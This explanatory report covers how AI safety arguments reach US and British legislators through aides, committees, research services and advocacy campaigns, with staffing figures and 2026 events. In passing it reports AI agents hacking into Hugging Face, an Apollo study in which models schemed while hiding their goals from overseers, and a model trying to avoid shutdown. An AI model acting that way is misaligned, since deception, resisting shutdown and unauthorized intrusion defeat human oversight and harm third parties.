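# How AI safety arguments reach legislators through staff and advisers

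## Who in a legislature deals with AI safety, and how much help do they have?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could do serious harm and how people can prevent it. Legislatures took up the subject only recently, and few of their members have any training in it. Most learn about it from their aides, specialists on temporary placements, think tanks, lobbyists, and colleagues whose judgement they trust. How much these sources can get across depends a good deal on how many people work in the member's office, how long they stay, and what else they have to deal with that week.

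### The arguments and the proposals

Arguments about AI safety mostly concern misuse and loss of control. The misuse argument is that an AI model able to explain advanced biology or find flaws in software gives that ability to anyone with access, including someone who wants to make a pathogen or disable a hospital's computers. The loss-of-control argument is that developers train models to pursue goals and increasingly let them act on computers without step-by-step supervision, but training does not guarantee that a model ends up with the intended goals, and a capable enough one might act against its makers' wishes and resist correction. Either could cause mass casualties or very large damage, which people in the field call catastrophic risk. Sceptics reply that the worst scenarios rest on conjecture and that heavy rules would slow a useful industry. The loss-of-control worry became less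 abstract in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

The proposals that follow from these arguments mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A law might require them to publish a safety plan covering the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one, let independent auditors check that they keep to the plan, and tell the government when something goes wrong. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced at the end of June 2026, covers dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, describes it as the only bill to date that would have forced OpenAI to be open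 about the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act, which Moran co-sponsored in July, would require leading firms to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their own models. A roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, would go further and let the government itself halt the deployment of a model.

Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter, often decides who supports a bill. A weak federal rule that cancels stronger state rules could leave developers with fewer duties than before, while a company facing many different state laws has an obvious reason to want a single one. The effect of preemption depends heavily on a bill's wording. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico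 report that Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than itself, widen incident reporting, and add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

An aide advising on such a bill needs specialist knowledge to judge what an audit of an AI model can detect, what counts as an incident, and which state laws a clause would displace.

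### Who does what in Congress

A member of the House or Senate votes on every subject but sits on only a few committees, each with its own field. Personal staff answer only to the member. Among them, legislative assistants read bills, meet lobbyists and constituents, and recommend positions. Committee staff work for a committee. According to a University of Virginia description of the field for its economics students, they draft legislation, prepare background reports, arrange expert testimony and deal with the administration on policy. Leadership staff serve the Speaker, the party leaders and the whips, who have the largest say over which bills come to a vote.

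Two agencies support all of Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, writes reports and answers questions from any office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and investigates at Congress's request.

The chambers' telephone directories are the best source for the number of people in these jobs, because neither chamber appears to publish an authoritative count. Petersen (2023) counted the names in them for *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, and Petersen and Wolanin (2023) did the same for *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*.

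| Staff working in | House, 2023 | Senate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own offices | 6,680 | 4,162 |
| of these, in Washington | 3,707 | 2,507 |
| Committees | 1,170 | 1,194 |
| Leadership offices | 188 | 191 |
| Officers and officials | 1,190 | 467 |
| Whole chamber | 9,247 | 6,019 |

House members have about 15 staff each on average, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the district. Federal law has capped a House office at 18 permanent employees since 1975, with up to four more in part-time or similar posts. A senator has around 42 staff, with 25 in Washington, and so can have one aide work on little besides technology, which a House member usually can't.

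Most of those eight are not policy people either. They include a chief of staff, a scheduler, and people who handle the press and the front desk. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Omar Awan estimates that legislative staff supply about 21 per cent of the working capacity of House offices, and interns and other temporary workers another 19 per cent. Combined with Petersen's count, the figure for legislative staff suggests that each office has three or four people to cover all federal policy. Awan worked in the House's administrative office for 22 years, later as its director of strategy, and now runs a company that analyses congressional staffing data.

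An aide may work on two to six subjects in a day. AI competes for the aide's time with subjects such as farm subsidies, veterans' hospitals and the district's wish to keep a post office open.

### Pay and turnover

The median legislative assistant in a House member's office earned $78,605 in 2024 (in 2025 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). The median legislative director, who oversees the assistants, earned $120,715. On House committees, the median professional staff member earned $120,873, a counsel $147,428 and a staff director $216,522. An assistant who learns a technical subject well can therefore raise their salary by about half by moving to a committee, and people with the skills to assess AI systems could presumably earn far more outside Congress.

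Many congressional staff leave their jobs. LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* (2026) gives an average turnover index of 0.72 for House offices in 2025 and 0.29 for the Senate. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, defines the index so that 0.5 means half of an office, weighted by salary, left within a year. It is hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of the average House office's payroll left in a year, especially since the same review puts one member's index at five times the House average, which would be more than the office's whole payroll. The difference between the chambers is probably more reliable than either figure. 2025 was also an unusual year, since many Republican aides left for the new administration. Others left to lobby. LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* (2026) counts 866 members and staff who moved to lobbying in 2025,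 a record and 60 per cent more than the year before.

In *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), Awan told the House subcommittee that funds Congress that turnover takes up onboarding time, loses expertise and reduces legislative capacity, and that each office sets its own pay year by year with no reliable benchmark. His figures also suggest that the supply of future experts is shrinking. House offices had about 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a fall of about 16 per cent in the posts where congressional careers usually start. Interns, of whom there were more than 5,750 in 2025, have taken up much of the work, but only 13 per cent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it.

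Such an office has to be taught about AI safety repeatedly, because an aide who was briefed on model evaluations in the spring may have left by the time a bill comes up in the autumn.

### One aide for one subject

In October 2026 Irwin reported that no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Moran, a House member, was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI on his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. He wanted someone with experience in AI, policy research or national security. He told Irwin that other offices have a designated person for AI questions, but that for that person AI is "one of multiple things". The fellow would work alongside the legislative aide who already handles AI in his office.

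The finding covers only people whom House members recruit directly. It leaves out committee staff and the specialists whom outside organisations fund to work in congressional offices. Irwin's "appear to be" is also a sensible hedge, since nobody publishes a list of what each aide covers. Still, it is striking that none of the 441 House offices appeared to have a full-time AI aide in a year when Congress had bills before it on AI incidents, shutdown switches and chip exports.

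Moran wants one as much because of his committees as because of his interest in AI. He sits on Ways and Means, which deals with tax, on Ethics, and on the select committee on China, which has a team of technology aides but cannot send bills to the floor. He therefore lacks the specialist on committee staff that members of the main AI committees routinely have.

### Committee staff, and who hires them

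Technical knowledge collects in committees because aides can specialise there. A committee handles the same few subjects year after year, writes most of the legislation on them, and pays enough to keep some experienced people. Irwin describes how committee staff prepare briefings for the committee's members, whose personal staff then interpret them and fit them to their own member's priorities. Representatives who are not on the committee get the material later, from a colleague or a lobbyist, if at all.

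U.S. House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which covers most business regulation, listed 88 people in 2023, and the science committee listed 44. Those totals include both parties' aides, press officers, and everyone who works on health, energy or space. The number who could explain to a member how a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities must be much smaller, though no published count exists.

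Which party these people work for depends on the last election, because a committee's chair comes from the majority party and hires the larger share of its staff. In the Senate, this follows from a 1977 rule. According to the U.S. Senate's own history, the rule has committees set their staff in proportion to the party ratio among their members and guarantees the minority at least a third of the staff money. This makes sense in a body that legislates by party, because a chair needs drafters who share the chair's aims. The drawback is that when party control of a committee changes, much of its expert staff changes too.

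Control of both chambers is changing. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January, Democratic chairs will pick most of the committee experts on AI, and Republican aides who learned the subject over the past two years will compete for fewer posts or leave. Moran will be in the minority, so his new fellow looks like useful backup if he loses committee staff.

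It isn't yet clear which committees will matter. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands. A new committee would mean a new staff hired for this subject alone, which no existing committee can offer. Meanwhile, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. They want it to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to respond quickly by calling on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

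### The agencies, and the one that closed

Congress once had a nonpartisan office that analysed new scientific and technical issues, the Office of Technology Assessment. It began work in 1974 and covered subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Members could ask it about a new technology instead of relying on the industry selling it.

It closed in 1995, after Republicans won the House and Newt Gingrich became Speaker. The official reason was to save money. The new majority had promised to shrink the government, starting with the legislative branch, and pledged to cut committee staff by a third. Petersen's figures show that it did so, from 1,947 people in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. Gingrich also cut staff at the GAO and the CRS by more than 20 per cent, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on how Congress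 runs. The writer Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that the closure was meant to promote "deference to private industry". He works for an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, and motives are hard to prove thirty years later. First Branch Forecast's reading seems safer because it is about effects. It says that expertise and power moved to the House leadership and away from committees and ordinary members. The staff counts fit this reading, since leadership offices grew in the same year that committees lost a third of their staff.

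The CRS survived, and in the 2024 fiscal year it reported 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices, about 1,000 new reports and 2,500 confidential memos. But its managers became cautious after 1995, and in 2004 they told analysts to be "neutral" in public, which staff took to mean reaching no conclusions. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalled a time when reports could not end with a section headed "conclusion". This caution limits its help more on AI safety than on, say, the history of a tax credit. An aide can get a fair description of what each bill would do from the CRS, but will probably have to ask elsewhere whether the loss-of-control argument is any good.

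*Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that the share of senior staff who were very satisfied on this point rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023. This is evidence against the gloomier accounts, although the question covers policy expertise of every kind, and an office may be well served on Medicare and badly served on machine learning.

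Proposals to rebuild some of this in-house capacity are in circulation, and they differ a good deal in cost.

### Britain and the European Parliament

A British MP has a smaller office than a member of Congress, usually a handful of staff who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. An independent authority sets the budget for them. A Member of the European Parliament can generally have up to three accredited assistants at the Parliament, plus local staff at home. Neither office normally has room for an AI specialist.

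The larger difference is that the House of Commons and the European Parliament staff their committees with permanent, politically neutral officials, so an election doesn't remove the people who know the subject. Partisan advice comes from elsewhere, in the European Parliament largely from advisers to the political groups. Both legislatures also have research services that First Branch Forecast treats as models for the CRS. It calls Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology the "gold standard" for openness and two-way contact with outsiders, and notes that the European Parliamentary Research Service holds online briefings and publishes its reports. However, neutral staff do not write amendments with a member's politics in mind, as an American committee aide will.

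### What Senate staff may use

Aides could also learn about AI by using it. In March 2026 the Senate's sergeant at arms, who is in charge of its cybersecurity, approved the chatbots Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work with Senate data. 404 Media's *Here's the memo approving Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use in the Senate* reproduces the memo. House aides could use those three and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

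By September, the Senate sergeant at arms had authorised no agentic products, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*. The rules also barred the approved chat tools from accessing Senate drives or email on their own. An anonymous aide told NPR that vetting for particular uses was under way but gave no date.

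Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry policy group, called the security argument a pretext and complained that lawmakers were writing rules for technology many of them had never used. His group represents the industry that sells these tools, and the security argument is stronger than he allows, because AI safety researchers worry about systems like an agent with access to a senator's files. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, agreed that data could leak but thought incentives explained more, since the sergeant at arms takes the blame if something goes wrong and so has reason to slow adoption.

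A Senate aide drafting a bill on AI agents can't try one on Senate work and may first see one in a demonstration by somebody with a position on the bill. Some offices seem to have gone ahead anyway. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said in September that his office has an AI staffer named Albert that is good at research and "doesn't require a lot of pay". His office did not answer NPR's questions about what powers Albert or whether it complies with the Senate's rules.

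## How does an argument get from a researcher to a bill?

Researchers write papers for other researchers, and very few legislators read them. An argument usually goes from the paper into a one-page summary, then a meeting with an aide, an internal memo, a committee briefing, a hearing, and finally a draft bill that circulates for comment, though many arguments skip some of these steps. At each step, somebody has to retell the argument for people with less time and less background, and somebody can drop it.

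### From the paper to the aide

A study by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, shows how much of an argument can be lost early on. *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024) describes tests in which leading models were given a goal and put in environments that rewarded scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. Several models schemed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends the study for explaining loss of control to parliamentarians. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that warns British politicians that AI could cause human extinction. She points people to an Apollo video that covers the most interesting results in under two minutes, and she often refers to an article in The Times headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself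 from being shut down".

The headline describes behaviour that occurred in the tests, but it leaves out how often it occurred and that the researchers had built the tests to bring it out. A parliamentarian who remembers only the headline could easily think it happened to an ordinary user.

García Martínez keeps her pitches short because parliamentarians have to explain in their own words why they support a campaign, and in her experience they forget a dense pitch even if it persuaded them at the time. She is probably right, but a study's qualifications are the hardest part to remember, and a sceptical lobbyist would bring them up in the next meeting. Here the advocate decides what goes forward, by choosing one study out of hundreds and one finding from that study.

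The researcher then has to use the summary to get a meeting. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath, two pseudonymous users of the online forum LessWrong, discuss how Orpheus got meetings in 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. The policy paper Orpheus was working on was more than 20 pages long, and halfway through the trip to Washington Orpheus started bringing a printed one-page summary. Most of the meetings were with legislative assistants and the more junior legislative correspondents. An aide at that level decides whether the subject is worth a memo, and a more senior one usually decides whether the member sees it.

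Offices don't publish these memos, so outsiders know less about this step than about any other. García Martínez says that staff "filter and distill" information for their MPs. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, says one of the most common questions in his meetings was what some other group thought of his proposal, because most offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing. An aide in such an office probably writes more about who supports or opposes an idea than about whether the evidence for it is sound.

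### From the committee to the bill

If the member sits on the right committee, the argument can pass to the committee's staff, who decide what goes into its members' briefings. Sometimes only a few people make that decision. Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) profiles Alan McQuinn, who had handled AI for the Democrats on the House science committee since 2019 and had helped draft and negotiate the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He named workforce issues and standard setting among the committee's areas of focus on AI. An advocate who wanted the committee to focus on loss of control too had to persuade him or one of the few staffers in similar roles.

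The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. A witness in Congress usually gets five minutes to speak, and each member gets about five minutes for questions. These time limits favour people who can state a danger in one sentence, and leave them little time to explain how they know.

Arguments can also get lost in congressional reports. Green-Lowe describes two non-binding reports on AI that took up much of the two years before he wrote in 2025. Some members and many aides pushed for a full account of catastrophic risks. He says the words "existential" and "alignment" (the work of making a model's goals match the ones its makers intended) appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk for lack of rigorous evidence. Green-Lowe was lobbying for strict safety laws and was plainly disappointed, but readers can check his claim against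 the reports.

A discussion draft is bill text that circulates for comment before a member introduces it. Committee aides usually write it with lawyers from the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel. A law has to specify who must do what and who will check, so concerns that nobody can put in those terms tend to drop out. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators published a two-page framework on AI risks, which they had turned into a bill by December. By Green-Lowe's account, the bill covered only people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, not models whose goals differ from their makers' goals. Misuse is probably easier to legislate on because agencies already control access to dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, while no agency has an accepted test for whether a model has the right goals.

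Any member can introduce a bill. The committee chair then decides whether to take it up, and party leaders decide whether it gets a vote. Most bills go no further than introduction. A bill may keep only a modest part of the original argument. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

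Advocates can skip some of this by bringing bill text of their own. Aides kept asking Orpheus for it, and Orpheus had none.

### Three campaigns

Some advocates have written about taking the argument to legislatures themselves. Orpheus held two months of meetings with congressional staff, the Center for AI Policy made regular visits for about two years, and ControlAI mostly briefed British parliamentarians in person.

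| | Orpheus | Center for AI Policy | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | May and June 2023 | June 2023 to spring 2025 | Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 |
| Meetings | 50 to 70, with congressional staff | 406, in Congress | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed, plus eight meetings with staff alone |
| Request | Attention to AI risk, and comments on a licensing plan | Mandatory audits of the most advanced models | Public support for a statement on extinction risk |
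| Result, by their own account | About four well-placed aides who cared a lot | Edits to three offices' bills, none of which passed | One in three gave their support |

Orpheus had little policy experience and consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before going. Most were unsure whether it was a good idea, and one prominent figure asked Orpheus not to do it. A short mass email to aides who covered technology filled Orpheus's calendar. ChatGPT was about six months old, and aides wanted to know what a large language model was and how many companies were building the advanced ones.

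Orpheus had expected the aides to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most didn't. They asked how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many agreed that the danger was real but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else was. Only about one office in ten wanted to introduce a bill or play a core part in somebody else's. Orpheus thought most of the trip's value came from finding the few aides who cared and could help.

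Orpheus usually included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, rarely discussed it at length, and said afterwards that a second attempt would give it more emphasis. So Orpheus had already cut back the argument that is hardest to explain before any aide could. In a later review, Orpheus advised others to bring clear explanations of misalignment and concrete proposals such as draft legislative language, since by then officials accepted that AI mattered for national security.

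The Center for AI Policy brought legislators bill text. Its April 2024 model bill called for mandatory audits of the most advanced models and a small government office that could block a model's release. A year later it published a version meant to appeal more to Republicans, which shifted work from officials to private auditors. Its staff met for half an hour about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Regular meetings make sense because House aides change jobs often. The group also held expert panels and happy hours, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI dangers to congressional staff. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

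Green-Lowe was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of audits got him invited back to meet more senior staff. The aides in effect chose which policy he pushed for, though he says a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enforce it.

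His best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, such as one giving a safety office more powers. He doesn't name the offices because doing so would breach Washington norms, so nobody can check the claim. None of the bills passed, which he attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress. He was also writing an appeal for money to keep the group open, which gave him a strong reason to present its record well.

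ControlAI asked for more than the Center for AI Policy did. It wanted parliamentarians to acknowledge publicly that AI poses an extinction risk and to call for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told its staff that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. García Martínez emailed parliamentarians without an introduction, kept following up, and asked each one she met to suggest a colleague. She offered a 45-minute briefing, usually with a second member of her team. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many were relieved to ask basic questions.

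The briefing relied heavily on well-known names. García Martínez would show the one-sentence 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then its signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She noticed that parliamentarians scanned the list and sometimes remarked on a name they knew. She also cited a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

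Some parliamentarians objected that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good answer to doubts about their motives, though sincere experts can still be wrong. When one parliamentarian said a company's board would stop a dangerous project, García Martínez asked whether boards always work perfectly. Others thought it hopeless to control AI when governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. She took that as a reason to act before companies release the technology. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and people who had used a chatbot and found it unimpressive may have been the hardest to persuade.

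One in three is a much higher rate than four aides out of 50 to 70 meetings, partly because the campaigns met different people and asked for different things. A parliamentarian can agree to a statement on the spot, while an aide can only pass the request on, and backing a statement is a much smaller commitment than backing a bill. One in three amounts to roughly two dozen supporters. Just over a third of those briefed were MPs, about 25 of the 650 in the House of Commons, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which don't set AI policy for the whole UK. The count stops in mid-May 2025.

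All three accounts are self-reports by people who wanted their campaigns to succeed. The parliamentarians and aides selected themselves by agreeing to meet, and those who thought the subject absurd presumably ignored the email. Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that aides and parliamentarians are polite and rarely admit that a meeting was a waste of time, so both look for actions such as an introduction to a colleague. A signature is one of those actions, but it shows less commitment than a vote because a signatory hasn't had to accept a particular clause, defy a party whip or answer a company in the constituency that objects. None of the campaigns compared the people it briefed with similar people it hadn't briefed.

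### When members heard it from the researchers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that some of the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

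Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television the day after an Anthropic researcher's thread on AI risk that he had read all of it and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). A committee chair rarely gets a researcher's argument directly, without an aide in between. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that on the same Wednesday Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency for AI, Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress, and Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

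Bernie Sanders also invited colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September. In April he had held a public panel in the Capitol with four scientists from the United States, Canada and China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that he complained then of "no serious discussion" in the Senate of the threat from AI. The announced speakers for the September briefing were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* relays an NBC report that Hinton warned there might be only a year left to put safeguards in place before people lost control of AI. Afterwards Sanders spoke of a growing sense of urgency among members.

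Cotra could tell members about an attack she had examined herself, which avoided nearly every step at which details of the Apollo study were lost. But someone still chose the speakers. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* summarizes the records of the three speakers, all of whom had publicly warned of extinction or an AI takeover. The briefing included no scientist to argue that the danger is overblown.

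Coxon's message didn't spread entirely on its own either. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* recounts that he told the Wall Street Journal he had decided to leave by himself and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Researchers at non-profits quickly shared his posts, and some of those groups have funders with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money. Cruz, who had called the thread concerning, also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with such groups. Nobody had vetted Coxon for members in advance, so some of the discussion was about who he was and who was behind him. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed him on the substance. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10 per cent, while saying that current models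 pose a relatively low risk.

The most concrete result was a negotiation between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites Semafor's sources as saying that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the talks. That is probably true of their timing, but their content seems to owe more to earlier work. WLRN describes the Senate bill as a revival, and the House bills on audits and kill switches dated from July. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, used the news to promote a text he already had, calling Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing it. OpenAI had also emailed a number of offices on 9 September, urging them to pass safety legislation.

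Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes parts of the Senate draft. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their products. The draft would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". A warning about extinction had become a legal standard that officials and courts would have to define later.

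Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the AI safety movement had wasted an earlier chance. In spring 2023 Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alarmed Congress, but the movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to push it. By September 2026 it had both, but no law followed within weeks. The House had only one week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. On 29 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties still hadn't agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

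Three Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, went ahead in October with an AI risk management bill of their own. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026), Coxon told a public hearing of New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, the first three only after the council threatened to subpoena their companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm and called their answers "troubling at best".

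## Why do legislators rely on so few advisers on AI?

Ted Cruz read Jacob Coxon's thread himself, but most members who would vote on a safety bill will read neither the thread nor the bill. They will follow a colleague or adviser they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. This is sensible for members with three or four policy aides, and it gives a handful of members and outside experts a lot of influence over what Congress thinks about AI.

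### How cue-taking works

For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, Kingdon interviewed House members about how they had decided on fifteen issues in 1969. According to a journal's *Book Reviews* pages, he compared seven influences: constituents, fellow members, party leaders and senior committee members, interest groups, the administration, staff, and the media and other reading. Fellow members and constituents had more influence than the rest. Donald Matthews and James Stimson conducted their own interviews and concluded in 1975 that members who were unsure of a vote's consequences looked at how trusted, expert colleagues planned to vote.

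A year later another researcher looked for this pattern in voting records and didn't find it. The pattern is hard to detect because two members who vote alike may simply agree, represent similar districts or obey the same whip. Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, got round this by studying members who joined a committee in the middle of a session because someone else had died, resigned or moved. These newcomers soon know more about the committee's subject than most of the chamber, and the timing of their arrival has little to do with elections or a change in the agenda. Fong picked out the members who had often co-sponsored a newcomer's bills, his measure of trust, and checked whether they began to vote with the newcomer more often on that committee's bills. He compared them with similar pairs of members in which nobody had joined the committee.

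After 289 such appointments between 1979 and 2015, colleagues who trusted the newcomer voted with them slightly more often. Their rate of agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points from 73.5 per cent, or about four votes per Congress. But the average member had about 46 sources of cues like this. Fong multiplied the four votes by the number of sources and estimated that cue-taking decides 18.4 per cent of all votes, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 31.5 per cent.

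The multiplication probably overstates the total a little, since two trusted colleagues on the same committee will often influence the same votes. Fong thinks the estimate could also be too low, because newcomers are the least experienced experts on any committee. Joining a committee also gives a member some power over other people's bills, so some of the extra agreement may be politeness. Still, the estimate is much better evidence than interviews alone, where members may describe themselves as more thoughtful or more loyal than they are.

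Fong's account of the alternatives to cue-taking explains why it should be strongest on technical subjects when time is short. A member who doesn't understand a bill can study the subject, ask an aide to study it, miss the vote or go along with the party. Studying takes longer the more technical the bill is, and missing votes looks bad at election time. Following a committee member takes almost no effort. A colleague also knows how voters and interest groups will react to the bill, which a scientist often doesn't.

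Legislators get less guidance from their party on some votes than on others. Box-Steffensmeier et al. (2015) point out that most of what Congress does is neither divisive nor prominent, and argue that senators sometimes have to rely on each other's votes instead. Members can also take cues from outside groups. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, studied the letters members send colleagues to recruit support for their bills. They found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups were a strong cue for members with limited information early in a bill's life, and helped bills gain co-sponsors.

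Fong also found that agreement rose by about 4.5 points when the newcomer belonged to the other party. Within a party, it rose by about 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. His explanation is that a colleague in one's own party usually votes the way the party would have suggested anyway, while a trusted member of the other party sometimes provides new information.

### Cue-taking on AI

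AI safety is technical, and aides have little time for it. The party line is also unclear, at least among Republicans, since Trump called the danger a hoax in the same month that Cruz was negotiating a bill about it. In March 2026 Don Beyer, who is better placed than most to judge, guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy, and said the others were serious people without technical backgrounds, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*.

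A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI in April 2026 with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members asking about government workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, and military systems that might refuse to kill. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Some of the panelists sold AI, and a member who has to ask a panel this question will probably be guided by whoever answers most convincingly.

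Speaker Johnson went further in September, when he told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI development than the people doing it. He also said regulation had to be a partnership with the companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. In effect, he wanted Congress to be guided by the companies it would regulate. They know their models better than anyone else does, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept.

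### The specialists in the House

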